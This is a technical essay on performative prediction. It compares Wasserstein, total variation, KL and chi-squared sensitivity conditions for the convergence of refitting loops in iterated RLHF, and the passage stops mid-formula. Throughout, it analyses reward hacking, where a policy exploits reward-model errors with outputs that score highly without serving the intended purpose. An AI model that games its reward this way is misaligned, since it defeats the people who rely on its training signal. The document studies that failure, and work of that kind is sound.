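# Which distribution distance should bound sensitivity when a policy exploits previously unseen outputs

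## Refitting loops, unseen outputs and four distribution distances

In machine learning, a proxy is a model whose scores stand in for something its makers care about but cannot measure directly at scale. A bank's classifier stands in for whether an applicant will repay, and a reward model for whether people would find a chatbot's answer helpful. Once a proxy is in use, the things it scores tend to change in response. Applicants rearrange their finances to look creditworthy, and a language model in training drifts towards the answers that the reward model rates highly. The data used to fit the proxy then no longer describe the cases it scores, so engineers usually gather fresh data and refit it.

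Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies whether the refitting loop settles down. Its best-known theorems show that it does if, among other conditions, a small change in the proxy causes only a small change in the data. Stating that condition requires a distance between probability distributions, and different theorems use different ones. The choice matters most when the data shifts toward outputs that were absent or nearly absent before, as can happen when a policy finds a flaw in its reward model.

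### The loop with a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of tuning a language model to people's preferences, and its repeated form is a clear example of the loop. The language model is the policy, which produces a response to a prompt. The reward model is the proxy, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. One round goes as follows.

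1. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Human raters mark the response they prefer in each pair.
3. The developers fit the reward model to those marks. They usually assume that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the score, and they look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores, less a penalty (weighted by a number β) that grows as the policy departs from a reference version of itself.
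5. The adjusted policy generates the responses for the next round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small open models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the human raters so that the experimenters could check the proxy against a known standard.

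The fit goes wrong at step 4. The reward model's training data contain only the earlier policy's responses, and optimisation moves the policy away from those. In the first round, the standard's score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point (nats are the units of KL divergence, defined below). When the experimenters refitted the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds, the gap between proxy and standard narrowed from one round to the next, though the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

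More data from the old policy only partly solves the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as covariate shift under misspecification. Misspecification here means that no reward model in the family being fitted matches human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which responses the data contain. Even unlimited data from the first policy would therefore give the best fit for that policy and generally a worse fit for later ones.

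Refitting can also make matters worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a failure in which the policy concentrates on the reward model's errors and the data from that region reinforce them at the next fit. In the paper's small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true utility. The outputs that drive such a collapse are exploits, which the proxy scores highly although they do not serve the purpose it stands for. Since the loop improves and levels off in one set of experiments but degrades in another, it would be useful to know in advance which to expect.

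### The distribution map and the stable point

The general form of the loop comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020. Write θ for the parameters of the proxy. The distribution map D takes each θ to a distribution D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that proxy. Refitting, which the paper calls repeated risk minimization, means choosing the next proxy to minimise expected loss on the data that the current one induced:

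$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here z is a single data point and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of proxy θ on it. A proxy is a stable point if deploying it, collecting the resulting data and refitting gives the same parameters.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y equals 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, so the proxy's parameter θ affects the outcome. The proxy predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is squared error. Refitting on the data that θ_t induced gives θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t. With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and a starting value of θ = 0, the successive fits are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, which approach the stable point, 0.25.

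A stable point need not minimize expected loss on the data it induces, though. In the coin example, that minimum is about 0.183, at θ = 1/3, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected after deployment give no reason to revise the model. A reward model could be stable in this sense and still induce a poor policy.

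The founding paper concerns populations of people who respond to predictions. Its main examples are a bank that sets high interest rates to reflect the risk of default and thereby raises that risk, and applicants who change their features to get a better decision. Wolf and colleagues explicitly interpret a policy as the responding population, and their D(θ) is the distribution of prompts and responses from a policy optimised against reward model θ. The formalism does not require the responder to scheme. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest road, which then becomes slow because so many drivers take it.

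This interpretation requires D to be a function of θ alone, so that deploying the same proxy twice yields the same distribution. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of starting the policy in each round. If every round starts from the same base model, the condition holds, apart from randomness in training. If each round continues from the last policy, the result also depends on all the earlier reward models, and D(θ) is no longer well defined. Their most robust method restarts the policy each round, which meets the condition, but it also pools the preference data from all rounds, whereas strict refitting uses only the latest data.

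In performative prediction, the proxy is the leader and the population is the follower. Gauthier and colleagues reverse these roles in the same loop, making the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, because they want to know what a policy would do if its training took the next refit into account. The sensitivity theorems apply to the setup in which the proxy leads.

### Sensitivity

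To say that D changes little when θ changes little, theorists bound one change by the other. In the general form that Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, use to compare earlier work, the condition reads

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'$$

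The sensitivity ε is the largest ratio of the change in the data to the change in the proxy. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues applies only when ε is below a threshold determined by the loss function.

A value of ε can be interpreted only when two distances are specified, one for the change in the data and one for the change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by Wasserstein distance. Li and Wai prove one result under Wasserstein distance and another under total variation. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses chi-squared divergence and bounds it by ε times the squared change in the proxy's predictions f, averaged over a base population, rather than by a change in its parameters.

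The choice of distance hardly matters in the coin example. Moving from θ to θ' shifts a share ε|θ − θ'| of the probability between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so the sensitivity is exactly ε under both total variation and Wasserstein distance. All four combinations of X and Y had positive probability from the start, so no deployment can introduce a new one.

RLHF is more sensitive. Wolf and colleagues remark that their map is "generally not ε-sensitive", because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy optimised against it. They do not measure this, but a short calculation supports them. The exact maximiser of a score with a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so raising the score of one response by 0.001 multiplies its odds against any other response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.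 However, a trained policy stops well short of the exact maximiser, and strictly speaking the calculation points to an enormous ε in total variation, not to the absence of any finite ε. Whether ε is moderate, enormous or infinite depends on the distance and on how probable the favoured responses were initially.

### Support, density ratios and two kinds of unseen output

Let P be the old distribution of outputs and Q the new one, and let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities they assign to an output z. For continuous outputs, p and q are densities, and integrals replace sums. The support of P is the set of outputs with p(z) > 0. The density ratio at z is q(z)/p(z), the factor by which z has become more or less common.

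An output can be "unseen" in two ways. It may lie outside the support of P, so that p(z) = 0 and no amount of old data would contain it, or it may lie inside the support but have such a low probability that the finite old data set probably doesn't contain it. An engineer can't tell these cases apart by looking at the data, but some of the distances below are infinite in the first case and can be finite in the second.

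Language models seem to belong entirely to the second situation. They produce probabilities through a softmax, a function whose values are always positive, so every string of tokens (words or word fragments) up to the length limit has some probability, however small. Gauthier and colleagues assume positivity because it keeps the KL penalty well defined.

A response can have probability exactly zero in sampled data even when the underlying language model gives it a positive probability, because developers often truncate the model when they sample from it. Under top-p sampling, the generator keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, enough to make up a share p of the total probability, and drops the rest. Wolf and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 for generating responses and 1.0 during reinforcement learning. With those settings, a response that needs even one dropped token has zero probability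 of appearing in the reward model's data, but the policy can still produce it during training and earn a score for it.

### Four distances

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects the definitions of ten distribution distances and the inequalities among them. Four of the ten are relevant here.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is defined using a ground distance d(x, y) between single outputs. P is like a heap of earth that has to be reshaped into Q.

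$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{J}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim J}\, d(X,Y)$$

Here J ranges over all joint distributions with marginals P and Q. Each J is a plan for moving probability to turn P into Q, and W1 is the smallest average distance that any such plan moves it.

Total variation (TV) makes no use of a ground distance:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\, |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event A. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that TV equals W1 when the ground distance is 1 between any two different outputs. TV therefore measures how much probability has to move, but not how far.

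KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, is the average log density ratio, taken under the distribution that comes first in the brackets:

$$KL(Q\Vert P) = \sum_z q(z)\, \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

It measures how much more probable a typical new output is under Q than under P, on a natural logarithmic scale.

Chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability, taken under the distribution that comes second:

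$$\chi^2(Q\Vert P) = \sum_z \frac{(q(z) - p(z))^2}{p(z)}$$

It asks by what fraction each output's probability has changed, squares the answer, and averages over the old distribution.

If Q gives positive probability to an output that P gives none, both KL(Q‖P) and χ²(Q‖P) are infinite. This mismatch alone does not make W1 or TV infinite. TV never exceeds 1, and on a bounded space W1 never exceeds the largest distance between two outputs.

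Gibbs and Su point out that TV, KL and χ² each average, under P, some function of the density ratio x = q(z)/p(z). The function is |x − 1|/2 for TV, x log x for KL, and (x − 1)² for χ². As an output becomes x times more common, its weight in the average grows in proportion to x under TV, a little faster than that under KL, and with the square of x under χ². None of the three functions includes the ground distance between outputs, so an exploit that closely resembles an ordinary answer counts the same as one that resembles nothing in the old data. W1 depends on the ground distance and does not use the density ratio.

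Conventions differ between papers, so they are worth checking. Some authors define TV as twice the quantity above. For χ², Gibbs and Su warn that the order of the arguments varies from author to author, as it does in the performative-prediction literature. Mofakhami and colleagues divide by the density of the distribution they name second, while Li and Wai, restating the same condition, divide by the density of the first.

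### The ordering on a bounded space

If no two outputs lie further apart than some finite diameter, three of the four measures fall into line:

$$W_1(P,Q) \;\le\; \mathrm{diameter}\cdot TV(P,Q) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{diameter}}{2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\Vert P)}$$

The first inequality holds because TV is the amount of probability that has to move, and none of it has to travel further than the diameter. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For KL, Gibbs and Su list 2·TV² ≤ KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), with both divergences taken in the same direction. A map that moves little in χ² therefore moves little in the other three measures, so χ² sensitivity is the strongest assumption of the four and, on a bounded space, W1 sensitivity is the weakest.

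In general, these relations do not hold in reverse. For W1 and TV, *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which is a flat distribution with n ripples. Its TV distance from the flat distribution is 1/π, about 0.32, for every n. The W1 distance is 1/(2πn), or about 0.0016 at n = 100, because the excess probability in each ripple only has to move to the next trough.

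In one of Li and Wai's performative prediction experiments, 800 data points all shift by an amount proportional to θ. Two slightly different proxies then produce two clouds of points that, barring coincidences, have no point in common. Every point in the new cloud is therefore an unseen output in the strict sense, although it lies very close to an old point. W1 between the clouds is small, in proportion to the change in θ, but TV is 1, its maximum, and χ² is infinite in both directions.

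On a finite set, however, W1 does bound TV. Gibbs and Su show that d_min · TV ≤ W1, where d_min is the distance between the two closest outputs. The bound applies to texts up to a given length over a fixed vocabulary, since they form a finite set. But it is weak if the ground distance puts two paraphrases very close together, because d_min is then close to zero. TV gives no similar bound on χ², even when there are only two outputs.

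### The two-group example

In this example, the outputs fall into two groups, B for exploits and A for everything else. The old policy produces an exploit with probability P(B) = 0.000001, and after optimisation against the proxy this rises to Q(B) = 0.01. Optimisation leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Every output in B lies at ground distance R from every output in A. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with P(B) = 0.

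| Measure | P(B) = 0.000001, Q(B) = 0.01 | P(B) = 0, Q(B) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| W1 | 0.010 R | 0.010 R |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.082 | infinite |
| χ²(Q‖P) | 100 | infinite |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The first two rows follow from moving about 0.01 of the probability from A to B, a distance of R. For χ²(Q‖P), B's probability changes by 0.009999. Squaring that and dividing by B's probability under P, one in a million, gives 99.98, and group A adds only 0.0001. For KL(Q‖P), group B contributes 0.01 × log(10,000), or 0.092, and group A subtracts 0.010 because its outputs have become slightly less likely.

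The density ratio on B is 10,000, and KL and χ² differ so much (0.082 against 100) because they weight that ratio differently. The gap widens as the exploits become rarer in the old distribution. With P(B) at one in a trillion, χ²(Q‖P) is about 100 million, while KL(Q‖P) is only 0.22. TV and W1 are unchanged to the digits shown. Once P(B) is small enough, they depend almost entirely on where the probability ended up, rather than on how rare those outputs used to be.

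Suppose the change of proxy that causes the shift has size 0.1 in the theorem's norm. Then the sensitivity ε is at least 0.1 for TV, at least 0.1 R for W1, and at least 10,000 for χ², where the denominator is the squared change, 0.01. If P(B) is zero, the χ² sensitivity is not finite. All these figures describe the same shift, which leaves 99 outputs out of 100 unchanged.

The previous section's inequalities are very loose here, with a middle term of 0.01 times the diameter and a right-hand term of 5 times the diameter. Since TV cannot exceed 1, an upper bound of 5 on it is uninformative. Someone who knew only that χ² was 100 could not tell this small leak of probability from a complete change of behaviour.

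The last two rows of the table show how much the order matters. χ²(P‖Q) divides by Q's probabilities, and Q gives B a probability of 0.01, so χ²(P‖Q) is only 0.010, while χ²(Q‖P) is 100. KL(P‖Q) is also small because it averages over old outputs, hardly any of which are in B. Both χ²(P‖Q) and KL(P‖Q) stay small and finite even when P(B) is zero. The penalty in RLHF has the policy first and the reference second, so it corresponds to KL(Q‖P), which can become infinite. The order matters less for the sensitivity condition of Mofakhami and colleagues. They require the inequality for every pair of proxies in both orders, so the larger of the two values is the one that counts.

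We cannot tell from data which column of the table applies. The chance that 100,000 independent draws from the first P contain no member of B is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.905, so about nine in ten samples of that size would look the same as if P(B) were zero. Samples in actual experiments can be far smaller. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 prompts per round, with two responses to each, and 2,000 draws would miss B 99.8% of the time. After the shift, around 20 in every 2,000 responses are exploits, which is enough to notice easily, but by then the policy has already trained against a reward model fitted without them.

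Estimates of the divergence are also unreliable. An analyst who knows Q(B) exactly might estimate P(B) by counting exploits in 100,000 old outputs. If the count is zero, the estimate of χ²(Q‖P) is infinite. If the count is one, which happens about 9% of the time, the estimate of P(B) is 0.00001 and the estimate of χ² is about 10. Higher counts give lower estimates of χ², so no possible count gives an estimate near the true value of 100. By contrast, the estimate of TV is 0.01 for any likely count.

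## What the convergence proof needs from a distance

The shift in the two-group example is 0.01 in total variation and 100 in chi-squared divergence. To judge from either number whether refitting will converge, an engineer needs to know how a convergence proof uses the distance. In their theorem, Perdomo and colleagues use it only to bound how much the average gradient of the loss changes when the data change. Another measure can replace it if it bounds the same change, but each measure requires a different condition on the loss.

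### The theorem and its assumptions

The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the vector of rates at which the loss on data point z changes with each parameter of the proxy. G(θ) is the proxy obtained by refitting on data from D(θ). The parameters range over a closed convex set, and the theorem assumes three things.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, for some γ > 0. This means that ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ') + ∇ℓ(z; θ')·(θ − θ') + (γ/2)‖θ − θ'‖² for every z and all θ, θ'. The loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so every data distribution has exactly one best fit.
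- The gradient is β-Lipschitz in the data, so that ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z'; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z'‖. Perdomo and colleagues also require the same bound when θ changes and z stays fixed, although their proof for full refitting never uses it.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with W1 as the distance between distributions.

The conclusion is

$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta')\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert \theta - \theta'\rVert$$

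If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting brings any two proxies closer together. The loop then converges to a single stable point from any start, and its distance from that point shrinks by at least this factor every round. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.001. (Readers who look the result up should know that *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) prints the ratio upside down, as εγ/β. That must be a slip, since more curvature would then make refitting less stable.)

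In the biased-coin example, γ is 2, β is 2 on the four possible data points, and ε is 0.2, so the theorem predicts that each fit's distance from the stable point will be 0.2 times the previous fit's distance. The successive fits of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 match this exactly, with distances of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if any one assumption fails, and Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples. Suppose the loss is squared error on a single number and deploying θ puts all the data at 1 + εθ. Refitting then returns 1 + εθ, so with ε = 1 a loop that starts at 0 goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. Without strong convexity, refitting can fail to converge even when ε is tiny. If the loss is βyθ, parameters lie between −1 and 1, and all the data is at y = εθ, refitting alternates between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts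 at exactly 0.

A discontinuous map can also prevent a stable point from existing. If the outcome is always 1 when θ is below ½ and always 0 otherwise, refitting under squared error alternates between 1 and 0. A policy would produce such a jump if it switched entirely to an exploit once the exploit scored higher than the best honest answer. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work on convergence relies on a Lipschitz condition, which excludes such jumps.

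The conditions that Mofakhami and colleagues describe as necessary and sufficient are necessary only in the sense that some loops that violate them fail to converge. Others can violate them and still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with repeated gradient descent, a related procedure that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting fully and has a stricter threshold. None of the sensitivities they tried met that threshold, yet the loop converged for the smaller ones. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that a loop will diverge.

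### The proof, line by line

Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ') be the two refitted proxies, and let F and F' be the expected losses under D(θ) and D(θ').

1. F is an average of γ-strongly convex losses, so it is γ-strongly convex too. Hence F(a) ≥ F(b) + ∇F(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².
2. Since a minimises F, strong convexity also gives F(b) ≥ F(a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖². Adding this to the inequality in line 1 gives γ‖a − b‖² ≤ ∇F(b)·(b − a).
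3. Since b minimises F', a small step from b towards a cannot reduce F'. Hence ∇F'(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0, and subtracting this term gives γ‖a − b‖² ≤ (∇F(b) − ∇F'(b))·(b − a).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing by γ‖a − b‖ gives

$$\lVert a - b\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\lVert \nabla F(b) - \nabla F'(b)\rVert$$

5. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖∇F(b) − ∇F'(b)‖ ≤ β·W1(D(θ), D(θ')).
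6. Sensitivity gives W1(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ ε‖θ − θ'‖, which completes the inequality. The Banach fixed-point theorem then turns the contraction into convergence.

The gradient shift, ∇F(b) − ∇F'(b), is the change in the expected gradient when the data change and the proxy stays fixed at b. Lines 1 to 4 bound how far the refitted proxy moves by the gradient shift alone. They involve no distance between distributions, and they hold even if the old and new data have no output in common.

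A large change in the data can therefore leave the refit unchanged. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the loss ½‖z − θ‖², whose gradient is θ − z, so the gradient shift is the difference between the old and new means. Suppose the old data all sit at 0 and the new data split evenly between −100 and 100. W1 is 100, TV is 1 (its maximum), and KL and χ² are infinite, but the mean is still 0, so refitting returns the same proxy.

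The distance enters at line 5, which *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) isolates as a lemma with a short proof. Let v be a vector of length 1. The gradient's component along v, v·∇ℓ(z; b), is a numerical function of z that changes by at most β per unit of distance. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1 equals the largest difference in expectation between the two distributions over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The component's expectation can therefore change by at most β·W1. Choosing v to point along the gradient shift gives line 5.

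Drusvyatskiy and Xiao use the lemma to treat the response of the data as an error in the gradient that shrinks in proportion to the distance from the stable point. This lets them analyse a range of training algorithms besides full refitting. The same step appears in *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2022), where two sides have opposed objectives, and in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025), where the data take time to settle after each decision.

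### Four ways to bound the gradient shift

Duality puts W1 in a larger family, the integral probability metrics. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, define them as

$$d_{\mathcal{G}}(P,Q) = \sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_P\, g - \mathbb{E}_Q\, g\big|$$

for a chosen class 𝒢 of functions. If 𝒢 contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the metric is W1. If 𝒢 contains the functions with values between 0 and 1, it is TV.

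The length of the gradient shift is a metric of this form, whose class consists of the gradient's components v·∇ℓ(z; b) in every direction v. Line 5 holds because these components, divided by β, belong to the class that defines W1. If the gradient has bounded length instead, its components, after rescaling, belong to the class that defines TV. KL and χ² also bound a difference in expectations when the function varies little enough under the old distribution, although they are not integral probability metrics.

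The table applies this to all four measures, where P is the old distribution, Q is the new one and Δθ is the change in the proxy. It combines known inequalities with lines 1 to 4 of the proof. In the last column, only the W1 entry is a published theorem. The other entries are derived here, because none of the works cited sets out the four rows together.

| Condition on the loss gradient | Bound on the gradient shift | Sensitivity assumption | Refitting contracts if |
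|---|---|---|---|
| β-Lipschitz in the data | β·W1(P, Q) | W1 ≤ ε‖Δθ‖ | εβ/γ < 1 |
| Length at most M | 2M·TV(P, Q) | TV ≤ ε‖Δθ‖ | 2Mε/γ < 1 |
| Variance at most σ² under P, in every direction | σ√χ²(Q‖P) | χ² ≤ ε‖Δθ‖² | σ√ε/γ < 1 |
| Sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ, in every direction | σ√(2KL(Q‖P)) | KL ≤ ε‖Δθ‖² | σ√(2ε)/γ < 1 |

Each component of the gradient lies between −M and M, so if the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is small, that component's average differs little between them, by at most 2M · TV.

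For χ², let h be one component of the gradient. The change in its expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q h - \mathbb{E}_P h = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)\big(h-\mathbb{E}_P h\big)\right]$$

Under P, the first factor has mean square χ²(Q‖P), and the second has mean square σ², the variance of h. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound σ√χ².

The KL bound requires h to be sub-Gaussian under P, which is a stronger condition than finite variance. A function h is sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ if log E_P exp(t(h − E_P h)) ≤ σ²t²/2 for every number t, which means roughly that its extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every bounded function is sub-Gaussian for some σ. Agrawal and Horel restate the known result that the bound σ√(2KL) holds for every new distribution Q exactly when h is sub-Gaussian with parameter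 σ. A loss whose gradient has heavier tails than this therefore has no such bound in KL.

The convergence proof needs the squares in the sensitivity assumptions for χ² and KL. If χ² grew in proportion to ‖Δθ‖, the bound on the gradient shift would grow with the square root of ‖Δθ‖. For small changes, the square root is far larger than ‖Δθ‖, so the proof would fail near the stable point, where it has to work. This is presumably why Mofakhami and colleagues bound χ² by a squared change.

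Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, describes matching conditions on the loss with conditions on the shift as an art. For example, the loss ½‖z − θ‖² has gradient θ − z, which is Lipschitz in z with constant β = 1. If the data are unbounded, no finite M bounds the gradient's norm, so W1 suits this loss but TV doesn't.

A hinge loss, which is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, has the opposite problem. Its gradient is bounded if the data are, but the gradient jumps at the kink, so no β exists. Perdomo and colleagues use a loss of this type for another counterexample, in which refitting oscillates between 2 and −1/(2ε) for any positive W1 sensitivity ε. A bound on TV sensitivity would exclude this example, because each deployment puts all the data at a single point, and moving that point even slightly gives a TV of 1.

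### Constants on outputs nobody has produced

The bounds are only as reliable as the values used for β, M and σ. Perdomo and colleagues require their conditions on the loss to hold on the union of the supports of D(θ) over all possible θ, including proxies that nobody has deployed. β and M must therefore cover every output that some proxy could elicit. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), which works with gradients with respect to predictions, defines its M as a supremum over all inputs, labels and parameters. Data from past rounds give only lower limits on such constants, namely the steepest slope or longest gradient observed so far, and an exploit may exceed both.

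Even the founding paper computed its smoothness constant after running the credit-scoring simulation. The smoothness of the logistic loss depends on the squared length of the applicants' features, and applicants change some of those features in response to the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues say that an upper bound could be derived theoretically, but for simplicity they computed the worst case along the path the loop had taken. They also set the gradient's Lipschitz constant with respect to the data to 2 because labels are 0 or 1. That seems too low in general. Changing an applicant's label moves the data point by 1 and the gradient by the full length of the feature vector, so no single constant covers applicants with arbitrarily large features.

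*Flexible Optimization for Cyber-Physical and Human Systems* (2024) calls Lipschitz assumptions of this kind mild, because the ones on the gradient hold trivially when the decisions and the data lie in closed and bounded sets. A finite β exists here too, for any differentiable reward-model loss at a given setting of its parameters, because the texts up to a given length form a finite set. But the theorem needs ε to be below γ/β, so the size of β matters, and here β is a maximum over an enormous number of texts, almost none of which any policy has produced.

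Developers can sometimes fix a constant by design. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, every feature vector is scaled to length 1, and each data point is a pair of responses with a recorded preference. The gradient of the usual preference loss is never longer than the difference between the two feature vectors, so M = 2 for every pair, seen or unseen. A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ‖² supplies the strong convexity, and it cancels out of the gradient shift because it doesn't depend on the data. Refitting would contract if the TV sensitivity were below γ/4. This argument requires the features to stay fixed, but training a whole neural network changes them. The network's loss is also generally not convex in the parameters, which is why the neural-network theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues assumes convexity in the predictions instead.

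For χ² and KL, the constant σ depends only on the old distribution, so outputs outside the old support don't affect it, but they make the divergence infinite. Outputs that are rare but possible do affect σ, and a sample may miss them. Suppose that in the two-group example one component of the gradient is H on exploits and zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation under the old distribution is 0.001H and √χ² is 10, so the bound is 0.01H, almost exactly the true shift. But most samples of 100,000 old outputs contain no exploits, and estimating σ from such a sample would give zero.

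An unseen exploit can undermine any of the four bounds, through β under W1, M under TV, and σ or the divergence itself under χ² and KL. A small W1 shows that the gradient shift is small only if there is also reason to trust β on the new outputs, and the same is true of TV and M.

### Sensitivity defined through the loss

Since the proof needs only the gradient shift, it is tempting to drop the distance altogether and bound the shift directly. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, do something close to this, although they describe the quantity as a difference in prediction error. Their classifier minimises

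$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here the label y is 1 or −1, φ(x) is a possibly nonlinear transformation of the features, and C sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty on θ. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex with γ = 1.

For two deployed proxies θ and θ', let u be the unit vector that points from G(θ) to G(θ'). Each of the two data sets has an average, which is the sum of y u·φ(x) over the points where G(θ') has a positive loss, divided by the size of the whole data set. The map is ε-sensitive if the two averages differ by at most ε‖θ − θ'‖. Only the points with positive loss contribute to the gradient of the data term, so C times the difference is the size of the gradient shift's component along u. Line 3 of the proof uses only that component. Refitting therefore contracts when εC < 1,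 with no need for a ground distance, a density ratio, β or M.

The definition applies to any pair of distributions, even two that share no outputs, and it ignores changes in the data that would not affect the refit. As a statement about whole distributions, it requires less than any other condition discussed so far, but ε is difficult to measure.

Zhong and colleagues present C as fully under the user's control, so that one can measure ε and then choose C below 1/ε. But C also affects the refitted proxies G(θ) and G(θ'), which appear in the definition of ε, so changing C changes the ε needed for the theorem. A very small C achieves stability by giving the data little weight, so the fitted parameters shrink towards zero.

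The algorithm estimates ε each round from the two latest data sets and then resets C. In the experiments, it sets C to 0.49 divided by the running estimate of ε, because the finite-sample theorem requires 2εC < 1. The definition of ε covers every pair of proxies, but the estimate uses only pairs that the loop has visited, so it can be far too low if the policy finds an exploit in the next round.

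Even after the policy has found the exploit, the sample may not contain it. Suppose exploits make up one in 1,000 of the new outputs and each contributes 1,000 to the sum, while ordinary outputs contribute around 1. Exploits then add 1 to the true average. A sample of 500, the size of the paper's nonlinear synthetic data set, contains no exploits about 61% of the time, and the measured error then leaves out their contribution entirely. The finite-sample theorem's guarantee holds with a probability that depends on the standard deviation of the prediction error. The true standard deviation here is about 32, but the estimate from a sample without exploits would be about 1, so the guarantee would seem much more reliable than it is.

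Zhong and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than six other methods, but neither of their synthetic experiments tests a response that moves a small share of the data to a distant region where the gradient is extreme. In one, every data point's features shift in proportion to θ or, for nonlinear models, move to the lowest-scoring of 100 random points within a fixed radius. In the other, some labels flip.

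Some versions of their classifier exclude the thousandfold contribution. With a Gaussian kernel, φ(x) has length 1 for every x, so no output can contribute more than 1 to the sum. This protection comes from bounding the gradient in advance for all outputs, which is the kind of assumption Zhong and colleagues set out to avoid.

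## Wasserstein distance and the choice of distance between outputs

Wasserstein distance is the usual choice for the sensitivity condition. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen papers that assume a bound on it or, in the case of Mofakhami and colleagues, something stricter. In the founding paper, data points are vectors of numbers and the ground distance is Euclidean. Texts and programs have no such ready-made distance, so anyone who applies W1 to a language model has to choose one. The choice affects both W1 and the constant β that multiplies it in the convergence proof.

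### Why W1 became the default

Perdomo and colleagues give two reasons for using W1: it comes with a large stock of existing theorems, and the sensitivity condition holds in natural examples. Their main example is strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a better decision. A bank's classifier θ estimates each loan applicant's risk of default. An applicant with features x chooses new features x' to maximise

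$$-\,\theta\cdot x' \;-\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

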